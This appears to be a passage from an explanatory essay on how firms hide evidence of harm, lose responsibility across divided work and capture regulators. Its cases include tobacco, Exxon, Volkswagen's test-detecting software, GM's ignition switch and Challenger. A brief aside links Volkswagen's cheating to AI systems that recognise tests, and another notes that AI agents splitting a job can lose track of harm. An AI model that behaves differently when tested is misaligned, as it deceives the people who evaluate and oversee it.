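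The pollution estimates and Nordhaus's figure both show that profit is a poor guide to what a firm does for everyone else. A company will do too little research if it keeps only a fiftieth of the value of its discoveries, and it will also pollute too much if it pays for little of the damage. We can't subtract the pollution estimates from Nordhaus's figure to find out whether business does more good than harm, because air-pollution damage is a yearly cost from existing production, while his figure concerns the lasting value of new ideas.

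Nordhaus's result counts against any claim that firms are misaligned simply because they pursue profit. Under competition, firms pursuing profit have given the public a great deal that it wanted. But a firm's benefits to outsiders do not justify harm that it could cheaply have avoided. With the incinerator, DuPont could have kept making Teflon and still earned nearly all of the profit.

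## Withholding evidence of harm

DuPont's neighbours could not sue over a chemical they had never heard of, and its regulators relied on DuPont to tell them about it. Most organisations have some of the same information advantage over outsiders, because they test their own products, keep the records and employ the people who understand both. An organisation that suspects it is causing harm can therefore decline to investigate, as DuPont did in 1991. It can also keep its findings private, dispute what outsiders find, or behave better while someone is testing it.

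### When silence pays

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that hiding evidence can fail, because customers can infer from a seller's silence that its product is bad. Suppose half the makers of a product sell a safe version, worth £100 to customers, and half sell a harmful version, worth £40. Every maker has tested its product and can prove the result. Those with a safe product publish their results, so customers conclude that any maker who stays silent is selling the harmful version, and pay only £40 for it.

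Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this breaks down when customers can't tell whether a silent firm has any evidence. Suppose only half of the makers of each version have run the tests. Out of 100 makers, 25 publish good results and 75 say nothing. Of the silent makers, 25 are hiding bad results and 50 haven't run the tests. Half of those 50 have a safe product. A silent maker's product is therefore worth £60 on average, so a firm that hides a bad result can charge £20 more than one that admits it.

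Hiding evidence of harm works best when a firm can plausibly claim it didn't know. Insisting that nobody yet knows whether there is harm makes that claim more believable. A firm can also avoid finding out, which is tempting if courts punish firms more harshly for harm they knew about.

### The tobacco companies' open question

By 1953, several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. The D.C. Circuit's ruling in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009) says that the presidents of five American cigarette manufacturers met that year to plan a response and hired a public relations firm. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the firm's head, John Hill, persuaded them that funding science would be better than shunning it, because they could use research to amplify the sceptics and keep the controversy alive.

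The companies also agreed not to advertise their cigarettes as safer than one another's. A planning memo ruled out any claim that a filter or a special tobacco made a brand "less likely to cause you-know-what". This removed a check that competition normally provides, because a company with a slightly safer cigarette could otherwise have profited by telling smokers what was wrong with its rivals' products.

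In January 1954, tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the United States. They argued that smoking was not a proven cause of lung cancer and that the question needed more research. The industry held this position for more than forty years. It set up a research council and a lobbying body, the Tobacco Institute, and staffed their boards with its own executives. It spent some of the research money on "special projects" designed to produce favourable results and expert witnesses for lawsuits.

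The claim that the link between smoking and lung cancer was unproven was not absurd in 1954. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2006), the federal government's racketeering case, Judge Gladys Kessler found that scientists had not reached a consensus before the Surgeon General's report of 1964. But she also found that the companies acknowledged a link in internal documents in the 1950s while denying it in public. They kept denying it long after scientists reached a consensus.

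Official tar figures came from a machine that puffed on every cigarette in the same way. Smokers who switched to a low-tar brand still wanted the nicotine, so they took more puffs, inhaled more deeply or covered the ventilation holes with their fingers, and ended up with as much tar as before. The D.C. Circuit described evidence that the tobacco companies had for some time understood this better than regulators or public health experts did, and still sold these brands to people worried about their health.

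The government had sued in 1999 under a law written mainly to fight organised crime. The trial lasted nine months, with 84 live witnesses and almost 14,000 exhibits. Kessler found that the companies had suppressed research and documents and had deceived the public about disease, addiction, their control of nicotine levels, light cigarettes, marketing to young people and second-hand smoke. She rejected the government's claim that the companies had deliberately kept less dangerous designs off the market. The appeal court upheld most of her judgment, and the U.S. Supreme Court left that ruling in place when it declined to hear the case in a brief order, *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States* (2010).

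The judgment cost the companies far less than the $280 billion of past profits the government had sought, because the appeal court ruled during the trial that the racketeering law did not allow such a claim. Kessler instead ordered the companies to stop using words such as "light" and to publish corrections, which first appeared in newspapers and on television in November 2017. The companies paid more under a 1998 settlement with the states. That settlement also dissolved three of the industry's research and lobbying bodies, and Kessler banned the companies from rebuilding them, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* recounts.

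The companies' documents can't tell us how many people smoked because of the campaign, since some would have carried on whatever the companies said.

### Exxon's forecasts

Tobacco companies disputed other people's science, but the oil company Exxon had its own climate research programme. In 2015 journalists published internal memos showing that Exxon's scientists had warned executives about global warming since 1977. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) checked how accurate the company's forecasts had been.

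They searched 32 internal documents and 72 published papers and found 16 temperature projections in seven internal memos, written between 1977 and 1985, and five papers, published between 1985 and 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with outside researchers, and had reported other people's results for the other four.

Supran and his colleagues first compared the projected warming per decade with the warming that followed, up to 2019. A projection passed if the difference was small enough to be statistical noise. This is a little unfair to a good model whose users guessed wrongly how much coal and oil people would burn, so a second test allowed for that. It divided the warming, Δ*T*, by the change in forcing, Δ*F*, which is the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap, and scaled the result to a doubling of carbon dioxide:

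implied response = 3.7 × Δ*T* / Δ*F*, where Δ*F* = 5.35 × ln(later CO₂ / earlier CO₂)

Suppose a model assumes that carbon dioxide will rise from 340 to 410 parts per million and forecasts 0.6 °C of warming. That rise adds about 1 watt per square metre of forcing, so the model implies that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 2.2 °C. The researchers could compare that figure with the one implied by observed temperatures, even if the emissions forecast was wrong.

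Between 63 and 83 per cent of the projections were accurate. The average projected warming was 0.20 ± 0.04 °C per decade, which matched the forecasts of academic and government scientists. Because a vague projection is more likely to count as accurate than a precise one, the researchers also scored each projection against a forecast of no warming. A perfect projection would score 100 per cent, and one no better than the no-warming forecast would score zero. Exxon's projections averaged 67 to 75 per cent, similar to those of outside models.

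In public the company was much more doubtful. In a 1997 speech in Beijing, its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said the earth was cooler than it had been 20 years earlier. In 2000 ExxonMobil, formed by Exxon's merger with Mobil the year before, ran a newspaper advertisement headed "Unsettled Science". Exxon's internal forecasts were about right on average, but Supran and colleagues found that its public statements overemphasised uncertainty and disparaged climate models. Because these public errors leaned in one direction, they are less likely to have been honest mistakes.

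ExxonMobil replied that people who talk about what "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions. It pointed to a 2019 New York judgment that cleared it of misleading investors. That case was about how the company accounted for the future cost of carbon rules, and the judge wrote that it was "a securities fraud case, not a climate change case". The company has also said that its understanding developed along with that of other scientists. The forecasts support this claim, but the claim doesn't explain why the company's public statements differed so much from the forecasts.

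Exxon did, however, publish some of its projections in scientific journals, and outside scientists were publishing equally good ones. The public did not know how far Exxon's own experts agreed with those scientists. That agreement would have been persuasive, because an oil company stood to gain if the scientists were wrong. Exxon did the early research, but Mobil ran many of the industry's advertisements casting doubt on climate science before the two companies merged in 1999.

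The researchers are not neutral either. Two of them have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, and Supran called the study the "nail-in-the-coffin" of the company's defence in the Potsdam climate institute's press release *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (PIK, 2023). Their partiality matters more for their reading of the public statements than for the temperature comparison, which anyone can repeat.

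### Volkswagen's test mode

Volkswagen did not need to dispute the evidence against its diesel cars, because for years the official tests produced evidence in its favour. Regulators measured exhaust fumes in a laboratory, with the car on rollers and a standard pattern of speeds. The engine software used signals such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and the air pressure to work out when a test was under way. During a test, it ran the pollution controls properly. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. (Researchers now worry about AI systems that recognise tests.)

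The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, wanted to show European governments that diesel cars could be clean, and expected models sold in America to prove it. It commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to drive three cars around California with portable measuring equipment on board. In 2014 they reported that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally met the limit, so road driving alone could not explain the excess. Both Volkswagens had met the limit when tested in a Californian government laboratory.

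Volkswagen told regulators that technical problems and unusual driving conditions were to blame for its diesel cars' high emissions, and recalled cars for a software update in December 2014. California tested the updated cars and found that emissions were still too high. In September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next models, the company admitted that it had installed software to cheat emissions tests. The cheating software was in about 11 million cars worldwide. Nearly 600,000 of them were in the United States, including cars with larger engines that regulators later added to the case.

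Nitrogen oxides help to form fine particles and ozone, which damage the heart and lungs. Steven Barrett and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the excess emissions from 482,000 American cars would cause about 59 early deaths (range 10 to 150). Guillaume Chossière and colleagues estimated in 2017 that the excess emissions from cars sold in Germany would cause about 1,200 early deaths across Europe, where diesels were far more common. Both figures come from models of how pollution spreads and how many people it kills, so nobody can identify the individual victims.

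Diane Alexander and Hannes Schwandt (2022) measured the damage to children more directly in *The Impact of Car Pollution on Infant and Child Health*. They used the spread of the cheating cars across the United States from 2008 to 2015 as a natural experiment. Such research is usually difficult because poorer families tend to live near heavy traffic while richer ones avoid it, but families had no reason to avoid this extra pollution because everyone believed the cars were clean. Where cheating cars raised total car exhaust by 10 per cent, the share of babies with low birth weight rose by 1.9 per cent and acute asthma attacks among children rose by 8 per cent.

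### Who meant to deceive

In all three cases insiders had better evidence than the public, and outsiders made progress only when they obtained evidence that the organisation could not filter. Lawsuits and journalists uncovered the tobacco and Exxon documents, and the West Virginia engineers made their own measurements. But evidence that an organisation knew something does not establish who, if anyone, intended to deceive.

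Intent is clearest at Volkswagen, at least among its engineers. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars by means of false statements. It admitted that supervisors had approved the software after realising that they could not build a diesel engine that met American limits and attracted enough buyers. A German court convicted four former managers and engineers of fraud in 2025. It is less clear how much the top executives knew. Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive until 2015, denies wrongdoing. His trial opened in September 2024 but soon stopped because of his health.

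The tobacco companies argued that nobody had proved intent. A company chemist might know that smoking causes cancer while a press officer who denies it sincerely believes what he says. In *Response and Reply Brief for Defendants-Appellants*, they claimed that Kessler had wrongly combined what different employees knew and treated the total as intent to defraud. RJR (2010), the maker of Camel cigarettes, told the Supreme Court that there was no finding that any individual had said something he believed to be false. The appeal court had already upheld the fraud findings because it considered the evidence about senior executives strong enough without combining employees' knowledge.

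The dispute over Exxon is about what its public statements meant. A spokesman who stresses uncertainty may be describing a real disagreement among scientists or exploiting it. Exxon's scientists forecast warming, but their forecasts can't establish what each executive believed when he approved an advertisement.

### How much fraud stays hidden

The number of exposed frauds depends on both how common fraud is and how likely it is to be exposed. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) separated the two in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* by using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which had audited about a fifth of large American listed companies.

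In late 2001 the energy company Enron, a client of the audit firm Arthur Andersen, collapsed in an accounting scandal. Suspicion fell on all of Andersen's other clients, which also had to find new auditors. Journalists, the new auditors and investors betting against the companies' shares had good reason to look for accounting problems, so these companies faced more scrutiny than others.

The inference compares frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003:

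- Suppose a fraction *q* of companies are committing fraud and normal scrutiny catches a fraction *d* of them. The share of ordinary companies caught is *d* × *q*.
- Assume that Andersen's former clients were just as likely to be committing fraud, and that the extra scrutiny caught all of it. The share of them caught is then *q*.
- Dividing the first share by the second leaves *d*, the fraction of frauds that normal scrutiny catches.

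If 3 per cent of ordinary companies and 9 per cent of former Andersen clients are caught, normal scrutiny catches a third of frauds. The real data covered 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. The paper reports total cases and ratios, from which we can work out how many were in each group:

| Type of misconduct | Former Andersen clients caught | Other companies caught | Estimated share detected |
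|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed by auditors | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Accounts corrected for more than clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| All securities fraud | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| Accounting cases brought by the federal securities regulator | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

Dyck and colleagues trusted the first two rows most, because new auditors were most likely to find accounting problems. They combined these rows and estimated a detection rate of 0.33 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), so about two frauds in three go undetected.

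Between 1998 and 2005, an average of 3.39 per cent of large companies a year were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by 0.33 gives about 10 per cent, with an interval from 7 to 14 per cent.

Both assumptions can be challenged. Readers might suspect that Andersen's clients were unusually dishonest, because the firm had been convicted of obstructing justice, though the Supreme Court overturned the conviction. The researchers compared the two groups on eight measures of fraud or fraud risk from 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. The groups also looked similar in 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny should have faded.

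But Andersen had more clients in communications and transport, an industry group that had its own wave of scandals. Without those companies, the detection rate for fraud exposed by auditors rises from 0.29 to 0.59 and is no longer clearly below 1. The auditor figure is based on only seven former Andersen clients, so a few cases can change it a lot. The figure for corrected accounts barely changes, from 0.34 to 0.36.

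The other assumption, that extra scrutiny caught every fraud, is almost certainly false, which would make the estimate of how common fraud is too low. If the scrutiny caught only 80 per cent of frauds, the normal detection rate would be about 0.27 instead of 0.33. Extra suspicion of other companies after Enron would also make the estimate too low. But the estimate could be too high if nervous new auditors made clients correct accounts that were merely debatable.

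To get the 10 per cent figure, the researchers also applied a detection rate from accounting problems to all securities fraud, including cases such as the auction house Sotheby's, which didn't tell investors that its profits depended on price-fixing. Using the rate for all securities fraud, 0.47, gives 7.2 per cent. The researchers think this estimate is too low, because auditors would rarely uncover price-fixing however hard they looked.

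The companies settled, so no court established that these were frauds. The researchers excluded dismissed cases and settlements below $3 million to remove weak claims, and they call what remains alleged fraud because a settlement doesn't prove intent. Most of the data predate the reforms that followed Enron, so the figure may not describe companies today.

Other methods give similar or higher figures. Models that screen company accounts for suspicious patterns suggest that 18 per cent of firms manipulate them each year. A much broader estimate is that 73 per cent of chief executives manipulate their companies' accounts and only 6 per cent of cases are detected. These studies define misconduct differently, so they don't exactly confirm the 10 per cent figure. They all concern what companies tell investors, who have lawyers and can be alerted by a falling share price. They don't measure how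 often companies hide harm to their customers or neighbours.

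## Divided work and lost responsibility

An organisation can do serious harm without anyone in it intending to or even knowing about it, though the tobacco companies failed to convince the courts that none of their people had meant to deceive.

Suppose a bakery's buyer switches to a cheaper oil that contains traces of hazelnut. The designer reprints the old label because nobody told her about the oil. A complaints clerk hears from a customer whose lips swelled, and files the complaint under "taste". None of them would knowingly sell nuts to someone with an allergy, but their combined actions had that result. AI agents that divide up a job can fail the same way.

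Even if everyone sees the danger, each person may wait for someone else to object. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modelled this in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose *n* people would each gain *v* if the harm stopped, one objection is enough to stop it, and anyone who objects loses *c*. If they all reason alike, each objects with the probability that makes *c* equal to *v* times the chance that nobody else objects. The chance that nobody objects is then (*c*/*v*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

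If *c* is a tenth of *v*, a lone witness always objects. With two witnesses, each objects 90 per cent of the time, and both stay silent 1 per cent of the time. With ten, each objects 23 per cent of the time, and the chance that all stay silent rises to nearly 8 per cent, so a warning becomes less likely as the number of witnesses grows.

### The General Motors ignition switch

In the 2000s General Motors (GM) sold the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move the key from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving. The engine then cut out, the driver lost power steering and brakes, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. GM did not recall the Cobalt until 2014. It hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why it had taken so long. For his *Report to Board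 of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014), his team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected over 41 million documents.

GM engineer Ray DeGiorgio approved the ignition switch in 2002, although it took far less force to turn than GM's specification required. Drivers soon complained, and GM's engineers knew that the cars were stalling. But Valukas (2014) told the Senate in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* that the engineers investigating the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not know that turning the key also disabled the airbags. They therefore treated the stalling as an inconvenience to customers, and GM's committees debated whether any repair was worth the cost.

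In February 2005 GM warned its dealers, but not its customers, that the switch could cause a stall. It suggested that drivers take unnecessary items off their key rings. The next month, engineers offered a committee two possible "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch. Another plan was to replace the slot in the key with a hole, so that a heavy key ring would have less leverage. GM did not make that change until 2009, partly because of a dispute with a supplier.

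GM's ignition switch passed through "an astonishing number of committees" (NAFUSA, *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report*, 2014). The committees rarely kept minutes, and Valukas wrote that "no single person owned any decision" (quoted in World Socialist Web Site, 2014). Staff called it the "GM nod" when everyone in a safety meeting agreed on a plan and then nobody carried it out (MPR News, *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes*, 2014).

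In 2006 DeGiorgio authorised a change that made the switch harder to turn, but he did not change its part number. Investigators therefore believed that every Cobalt had the same switch, and they spent years wondering why the accident data differed so much before and after the 2008 model year. DeGiorgio said under oath that he did not remember authorising the change, according to an extract from the report in Fortune (2014).

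Other people had parts of the answer. The table draws on Valukas's Senate testimony and the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's June 2014 hearing, *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016).

| Year | What someone knew | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Emails told five employees that the switch now met the specification | Those Valukas's team could interview worked mainly on warranties, and the emails meant nothing to them |
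| About 2007 | GM's lawyers had a state trooper's report on a crash | In about six years, only a legal assistant opened the file |
| 2011 | GM's outside lawyers warned that it might have to pay punitive damages for its delay | The investigation languished, and DeGiorgio told safety engineers he had never changed the switch |
| 2013 | An expert working for a dead driver's family took two switches apart and found that they differed | GM took another ten months to recall the Cobalt |

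Divided knowledge may explain how the failure began, but it can't explain the whole delay. In a 2015 agreement with prosecutors, GM admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect from the spring of 2012 to about February 2014, according to *General Motors Agrees to Deferred Prosecution Agreement and a $900 Million Forfeiture*. The U.S. Department of Justice announced that GM also admitted misleading consumers.

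Valukas's account of the earlier years has critics too. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, told him that his report was a "corporate defense against criminal charges" and left out documents showing that GM's top managers considered stalling a safety defect. GM had commissioned the report, and Valukas was one of the lawyers who represented the company in the 2015 agreement. At the House hearing, Representative Jan Schakowsky also doubted that one rogue engineer could explain so much. But the report is critical of GM, and the company dismissed 15 people because of it.

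### Counting the deaths

GM at first linked 13 deaths to the switch. It then set up a compensation fund under an independent administrator, who accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries and offered about $595 million. According to the fund's final report, reprinted by Autoblog (2015), the fund made no rigorous engineering assessment of whether the switch had caused each death, and it deliberately ignored driver error. In 92 of the 124 fatal cases, the file contained clear evidence of a factor such as speeding, drink or drugs, or an unfastened seat belt.

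Some of the 124 people might have died even with working airbags, so the figure is not a count of deaths that the switch caused. But a driver's own mistake does not rule out the switch as another cause. The fund rejected another 349 death claims. Its deputy director said these "couldn't support any connection to the ignition switch", according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM ignition switch fund pays out $594.5 million* (2015).

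### Accepting a known danger at NASA

GM's committees left few records, but careful records do not guarantee a better decision. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. A rubber seal in a booster rocket failed, and the shuttle broke apart, killing its crew of seven. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged these seals, which the design did not allow for. Each time, engineers analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and recorded their reasons. When the shuttle came back safely, that level of damage became the standard for judging the next flight. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

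In her account, people mostly followed NASA's rules, and no single decision looked reckless to those who made it. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA officials challenged their evidence, and the company's managers overruled them. Unlike GM's engineers, everyone involved knew that a failed seal could kill, but they had become used to the warning signs.

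### Experiments on shared responsibility

The GM and NASA cases are famous because they ended in disaster, and many other things went wrong in both. Experiments can isolate the effect of sharing a decision.

Armin Falk and Nora Szech (2013) gave people a choice between receiving €10 and saving the life of a healthy mouse. Other participants traded in a market, where one person had a mouse, another had money, and the mouse died if they agreed on a price. People were more willing to let a mouse die for €10 or less in the market than when they decided alone. But unlike people deciding alone, traders bargain, see other people making deals, share the guilt with a partner, and may think that someone else will trade if they don't.

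Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested the last of these more directly. In their experiment, 124 people each decided the fate of one mouse, and 46.0 per cent took €10 and let it die. Another 128 people decided in groups of eight, each group with eight mice. Everyone who chose the money received €10, but if even one person did so, all eight mice died. Members chose at the same time and could not see each other's decisions. In these groups 58.6 per cent took the money, and every mouse died. (The mice were left over from laboratory breeding and would all have been gassed without the experiment, but participants learned this only afterwards.)

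The researchers explain the difference with a simple model. Suppose a participant would feel the deaths of the eight mice as a loss of *c* euros, and believes there is a probability *p* that all seven others will refuse the money. Refusing saves the mice only in that case, so it is worth *p* × *c* to her. If she cares only about consequences, she takes the money when *p* × *c* is less than €10. If *c* is €40, she would refuse when deciding alone. In a group, if she thinks *p* is 20 per cent, refusing is worth only €8 and she takes the money. Participants who expect others to reason this way have even less reason to refuse.

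Consistent with the model, participants who thought their own choice was less likely to matter were much more likely to take the money. Most participants still overestimated how much their choice mattered, since every group contained someone who took the money.

Sharing the decision also did harm because one person's choice could kill all eight mice. Even if people in groups had behaved exactly like those deciding alone, the chance that all eight would refuse is 0.54^8, or under 1 per cent, so this rule would explain nearly all of the rise in deaths from 46 to 100 per cent. However, people deciding alone chose whether to kill one mouse, and killing eight is worse. Falk and colleagues estimate from their model that only about 9 per cent of people would kill eight mice for €10 if the decision were theirs alone. In that case, about half of the groups would have saved their mice if nobody had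 used the others as an excuse, and the excuse would explain much more of the rise. Nobody has tested the 9 per cent estimate.

A second experiment replaced the mice with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. When people decided alone, 39.7 per cent kept €10, compared with 58.3 per cent in groups. When the groups repeated the choice, the share who kept the money rose by another 12.5 percentage points, while the share among people deciding alone hardly changed. In a further version, group members decided in turn and could see earlier choices. Once someone had destroyed the donation, about 95 per cent of those who followed took the money. The people who went first took it 43.3 per cent of the time, close to the rate among people deciding alone, perhaps because they could not point to anyone before them. Only 30 people went first, however, and by the second round 76.7 per cent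 of them took the money.

People can also avoid blame by handing a decision to someone else. In an experiment by Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher (2012), one participant could divide money equally among four people, choose an unequal split that favoured himself and a second participant, or let the second participant decide. The two who stood to lose could then pay to punish the others. When the second participant chose the unequal split, they mostly punished him rather than the person who had delegated the choice. The threat of punishment also made delegation more common. A manager who expects blame for a harmful decision therefore has a reason to let a subordinate make it.

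### Whether banks make people dishonest

Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel Maréchal (2014) tested whether working in a particular industry changes people's honesty even when they act alone. They recruited employees of a large international bank and asked some about their jobs and others about their leisure time. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results, earning money for each winning toss they claimed.

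A group's total can reveal cheating even when nobody can tell whether any one person lied. If 100 people each toss a coin ten times and report their wins honestly, the total should be about 500, and 560 would be very unlikely by chance. Bank employees who had first answered questions about leisure reported roughly the number of wins expected by chance. Those who had answered questions about their work at the bank reported significantly more. Questions about work had no such effect on people from other industries, and the researchers blamed the culture of banking.

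Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo (2019) repeated the experiment with employees of other banks, in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region, and did not find the effect. The first bank may have had an unusual culture, the effect may depend on the country, or the original result may have been partly luck. The evidence doesn't show that banking in general makes people dishonest. The failed replication matters little for the Wells Fargo case, which pressure to meet sales targets explains more simply.

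### People who refuse

Organisations also depend on people who can say no. In the mouse experiment, 17.9 per cent of the participants who were certain that their choice would make no difference still turned down the money. If the same share of people always refused, a random group of eight would include at least one of them about 79 per cent of the time. That one person can stop a harmful plan if the rules require everyone's consent, but refusing achieves almost nothing if the plan needs only one willing person, as in the experiment.

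Many harmful jobs in organisations need only one willing person, because managers can replace anyone who refuses. Andrew Fastow, the Enron finance chief who went to prison for his part in hiding the company's losses, said that if he had objected, "they would have just found another CFO". He added that this did not excuse him. Resignations can make an organisation worse if the most scrupulous people leave and more compliant ones replace them. But replacing people takes time, and those who leave may tell a journalist or regulator what they know.

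Speaking up can be risky. Schakowsky mentioned a press report about a GM employee who had apparently tried to raise the problems and lost his job as a result. Rewards and legal protection for whistleblowers may make employees more willing to take that risk. The booster engineers spoke up before the Challenger launch, but they had no power to stop it.

People can refuse to take part in a harm, or expose it, only if they know about it. They are therefore a better safeguard against deliberate wrongdoing, such as Volkswagen's test software, than against the kind of failure Valukas described. If he was right about GM's engineers, even the most conscientious of them could not have refused to take part in the harm or exposed it in 2005, because they thought the cars only stalled.

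## Regulators who come to serve the regulated

An employee's report of a danger to a regulator helps only if the regulator acts on it. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney, soon to be US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated American railways. Olney wrote that the Commission satisfied the public's demand for regulation although its supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would increasingly adopt the railways' view as it got older.

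Scholars have often quoted this letter as evidence that the railways controlled their regulator. Carpenter and Moss (2014) object in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that it proves only that one interested observer expected them to control it.

### Small groups with a lot to gain

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group whose members each have a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little. George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) applied this to government, arguing that an industry usually acquires its regulation from politicians in exchange for votes and money.

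The American government, for example, keeps the price of sugar high by restricting imports and by lending to sugar processors on terms that set a minimum price. According to *Sugar Program* (2023), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, these policies are worth about $100,000 to $190,000 a year to the average sugar farm and cost the average American consumer about $3 to $10.

Suppose that $10,000 of lobbying raises the chance of keeping the programme for another year by 7 percentage points. That increase is worth $10,500 to a farm that gains $150,000 a year from the programme, so the farm could pay for the whole campaign and still expect to gain $500. A consumer who loses $10 a year should spend no more than 70 cents on an equally effective campaign against it.

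Most of the roughly 14,000 sugar farms would rather let others pay for lobbying. But the largest 1 per cent plant a quarter of the crop's acreage. If gains from the sugar programme are proportional to acreage, each of those 140 or so farms makes between $2.5 million and $4.8 million a year from it, enough to justify paying for lobbying even if no other farm contributes.

Sugar users as a whole lose $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion a year, more than the $1.4 billion to $2.7 billion that farmers gain. Growers say they need protection from subsidised foreign sugar, but GAO found that the United States supports its growers more heavily than most leading producers support theirs.

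Confectioners are a problem for the theory because they are also few and have a lot at stake, yet they have failed to end the programme. Perhaps they fight less hard because they can pass much of the cost on to their customers.

Stigler also asked why industries seek rules rather than cash. The oil import quotas of his day cost Americans about $5 billion a year. Refiners would have been just as happy with a subsidy of $2.5 billion, but it would have attracted new refiners, who would have taken a share. He therefore expected any industry with enough political power to try to keep newcomers out. For example, the federal airline regulator had not let any new airline onto the main routes since it began work in 1938.

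Stigler's statistical evidence was mixed. Consistent with his theory, states in the early 1930s allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks, and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. He also tried to predict when each state would start to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, using the size of the occupation and how concentrated it was in cities. More than half of those estimates could not be distinguished from chance.

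### Voters and hidden information

Sam Peltzman explained in 1976 why regulated prices are not all as high as a monopolist's, as they would be if industries fully controlled regulation. In his model, an official who sets a price wants support from both the industry and the voters who pay it.

Suppose an official sets the fare for a ferry that costs £2 per passenger to run. At £2 the ferry company makes no profit. Raising the fare to £3 gives it a profit of £7,000 a week, and further increases of £1 add £5,000, then £3,000, then £1,000. Beyond £6, it loses so many passengers that profit falls. If each £1 increase loses the official as much support among passengers as £4,000 of weekly profit gains him from the company, he will stop at £4. The company then makes £12,000 a week, three-quarters of what it could make as an unregulated monopoly. If passengers were twice as angry about each increase,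 he would leave the fare at £2.

Peltzman's official knows what the ferry costs to run, but the legislature in Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole's (1991) model has to rely on a regulator to find out. In a simplified version, a water company's costs are either £60 million or £100 million a year. If the regulator proves that they are £60 million, the legislature lets the company collect only that much from customers. If he reports that he found nothing, the legislature allows £100 million, because otherwise a high-cost company would go bankrupt.

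For a low-cost company, the regulator's silence is therefore worth £40 million. The company can't openly pay him, but it can offer favours such as a well-paid job later. If it has to spend £2 to give him £1 of benefit, it can offer him benefits worth up to £20 million. The legislature could reward him more than that for finding proof. It could also reduce what the company gains from his silence, for example by reimbursing its actual costs instead of allowing a fixed sum. But a company that gets all its costs back has little reason to reduce them, so the threat of capture can raise costs even when no capture occurs.

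Laffont and Tirole concluded that an industry has more power over its regulator when it wants information hidden than when it wants it released. A company can publish good news without the regulator's help, but it needs the regulator's silence to keep information hidden.

### A test for capture

Stigler thought researchers could infer a law's real purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss argue that this method makes capture far too easy to find, because almost every rule benefits somebody. In 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi noted that large textile firms had stopped asking for changes to a rule on cotton dust once they complied with it. He presumed they liked that it kept out new competitors. But the rule could also have lasted because the public supported it, or because American laws and rules are hard to change.

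Carpenter and Moss propose that anyone who alleges capture should show three things:

- what the public interest required, in terms specific enough that someone could prove the account wrong
- how policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's
- what the industry deliberately did that plausibly caused a significant part of the move.

The public interest is the hardest of these to define. In ProMarket, a magazine published by the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Carpenter suggests defining it by the laws that Congress has passed. This doesn't work if the industry helped to write the law, as DuPont did with the 1976 chemicals law.

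Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Capture is weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if abolishing or completely replacing the regulation would be better for the public. Stigler worried mostly about rules that keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss think what they call corrosive capture, in which an industry gets regulators to weaken rules or stop enforcing them, has been a more common problem in recent decades. In those cases, abolishing the rules would give the industry what it wanted.

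They accept that their test will miss some real cases, since companies rarely leave a record of trying to capture a regulator. The test is especially hard to apply when officials have spent so long with an industry that they think the way the industry does. This counts as capture under the test only if companies set out to influence how officials think.

### What the revolving door does

Researchers have tested parts of the common assumption that officials who hope to work for an industry will go easy on it, and their results conflict.

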